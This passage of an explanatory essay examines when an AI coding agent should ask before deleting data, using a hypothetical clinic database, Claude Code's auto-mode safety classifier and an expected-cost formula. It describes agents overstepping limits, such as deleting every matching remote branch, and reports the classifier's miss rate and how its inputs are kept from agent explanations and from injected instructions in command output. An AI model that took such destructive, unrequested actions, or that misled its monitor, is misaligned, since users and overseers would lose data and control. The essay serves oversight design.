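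Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but not to ask more than necessary during simple tasks. They also want it to point out other bugs it notices while fixing one, without necessarily fixing them. This guidance would discourage some unrequested actions, but it helps less with a request like "delete the old test databases", because the agent may not realise that the request is ambiguous.

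Askell and Carlsmith hope that Claude will usually understand its situation well enough to work out for itself any rule they might write. It plausibly could work out a general rule, such as checking for backups before deleting data. But an agent could not work out who used `test_northgate` from judgment alone, any more than a newcomer could from general experience. Judgment could only help it recognise that it didn't know enough to proceed.

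Askell and Carlsmith say that firm rules make most sense when errors would do serious harm or individual judgment may not be reliable enough. Permanently deleting data that an agent did not create often meets both conditions. A company could therefore require the agent to get confirmation from the data's owner before any such deletion, and leave it free to decide how to do the rest of the job.

### What auto mode asks users to explain

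Claude Code's auto mode uses written rules, but a model interprets them. Its classifier has a fixed set of instructions with three sections that users can change: a description of their environment, actions to block, and exceptions. The description of the environment is the only part that most organisations need to fill in, according to Anthropic. Its documentation recommends writing the description as if for a new engineer and including:

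- what the organisation does and how it uses the agent
- where it keeps its code, and which cloud storage, internal websites and services it trusts
- where it keeps sensitive data, and who may see that data
- which systems count as production
- which parts of its infrastructure nobody should change without an explicit request
- any legal requirements or other special risks, such as several customers sharing a system

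The scheduling company could list Northgate under sensitive data or production systems if the person writing the description knew about the clinic. Anthropic suggests starting with the company's code repositories and main internal services, then adding more as the classifier blocks legitimate work. This is a practical way to remove unnecessary blocks, but it won't reveal that a sensitive database is missing from the description, because nobody complains about having too much access.

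Claude Code can also draft the description. It reads the project's instruction file, README, settings and repository addresses, along with the names of servers, storage and commands from recent sessions. It could not connect `test_northgate` to a customer from these sources unless someone had already recorded the connection.

The classifier might still have stopped the deletion, because it does not treat a general request as permission for a specific destructive action. Anthropic says the classifier would block an agent that responded to "clean up old branches" by deleting every remote branch that matched a pattern.

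The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. This prevents the agent's explanations from leading the classifier to a bad decision, and protects the classifier from malicious instructions in those results. But if the agent had found a server log showing regular connections from a clinic, the classifier would not have received that information.

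In March 2026, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases of agents exceeding what the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In the cases it missed, the classifier usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as authorising the action. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to production systems themselves.

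### When asking is worth the cost

Whether an agent should ask depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the probability that an action will do harm, *H* the cost of that harm, *c* the cost of asking, and *d* the probability that the person asked will notice the problem. Assuming that this person never refuses a harmless action, the expected costs are

> Acting: *p* × *H*
>
> Asking: *c* + (1 − *d*) × *p* × *H*

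Asking is better when

> *d* × *p* × *H* > *c*

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a clinic uses one of the twenty-six databases. Losing its records would cost the company $50,000, and a question costs $20 in staff time and delay. The choice then looks like this:

| What the agent does | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the databases without asking | 0.01 × $50,000 | $500 |
| Asks the support team, who would certainly notice | $20 + 0 × $500 | $20 |
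| Asks someone who notices 13.6% of problems | $20 + 0.864 × $500 | $452 |
| Asks the engineer, who doesn't know about the clinic | $20 + 1 × $500 | $520 |

Asking the support team is by far the best choice. Asking an inattentive person is only slightly better than acting, and asking the engineer is worse than acting because it adds a delay without reducing the risk. For an edit that someone could undo for $10, even a 10% chance of a mistake would cost only $1 on average, so the agent should go ahead without asking.

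The agent does not know the true value of *p*, and might estimate it far too low after finding no mention of a customer in the code. But it can calculate how confident it would need to be to delete the databases without asking. If the support team would certainly notice a problem, asking is worthwhile whenever *p* is above $20 ÷ $50,000, or 0.04%. The agent would therefore have to be at least 99.96% sure that nobody needed any of the databases. The prefix `test_` and a year without structural changes are not nearly enough evidence for that.

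The calculation also shows how to make a question more useful. The agent can raise *d* by asking someone who knows the customers and by including evidence, such as which databases have had recent connections. It can keep *c* low by asking about the whole list at once. Each unnecessary question costs $20 to answer, and frequent questions also seem to make people less likely to notice when one involves a dangerous action.

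Sometimes the agent can reduce the risk before asking. A tested backup that limits the harm to $2,000 would raise the threshold from 0.04% to 1%. The agent might also spend a few cents checking the connection log and learn that a clinic uses the database.

If the support team has gone home, the agent can delete any databases it has good evidence nobody needs, leave the rest, and tell the engineer why. Waiting until Monday to delete them would cost the company another weekend of storage.
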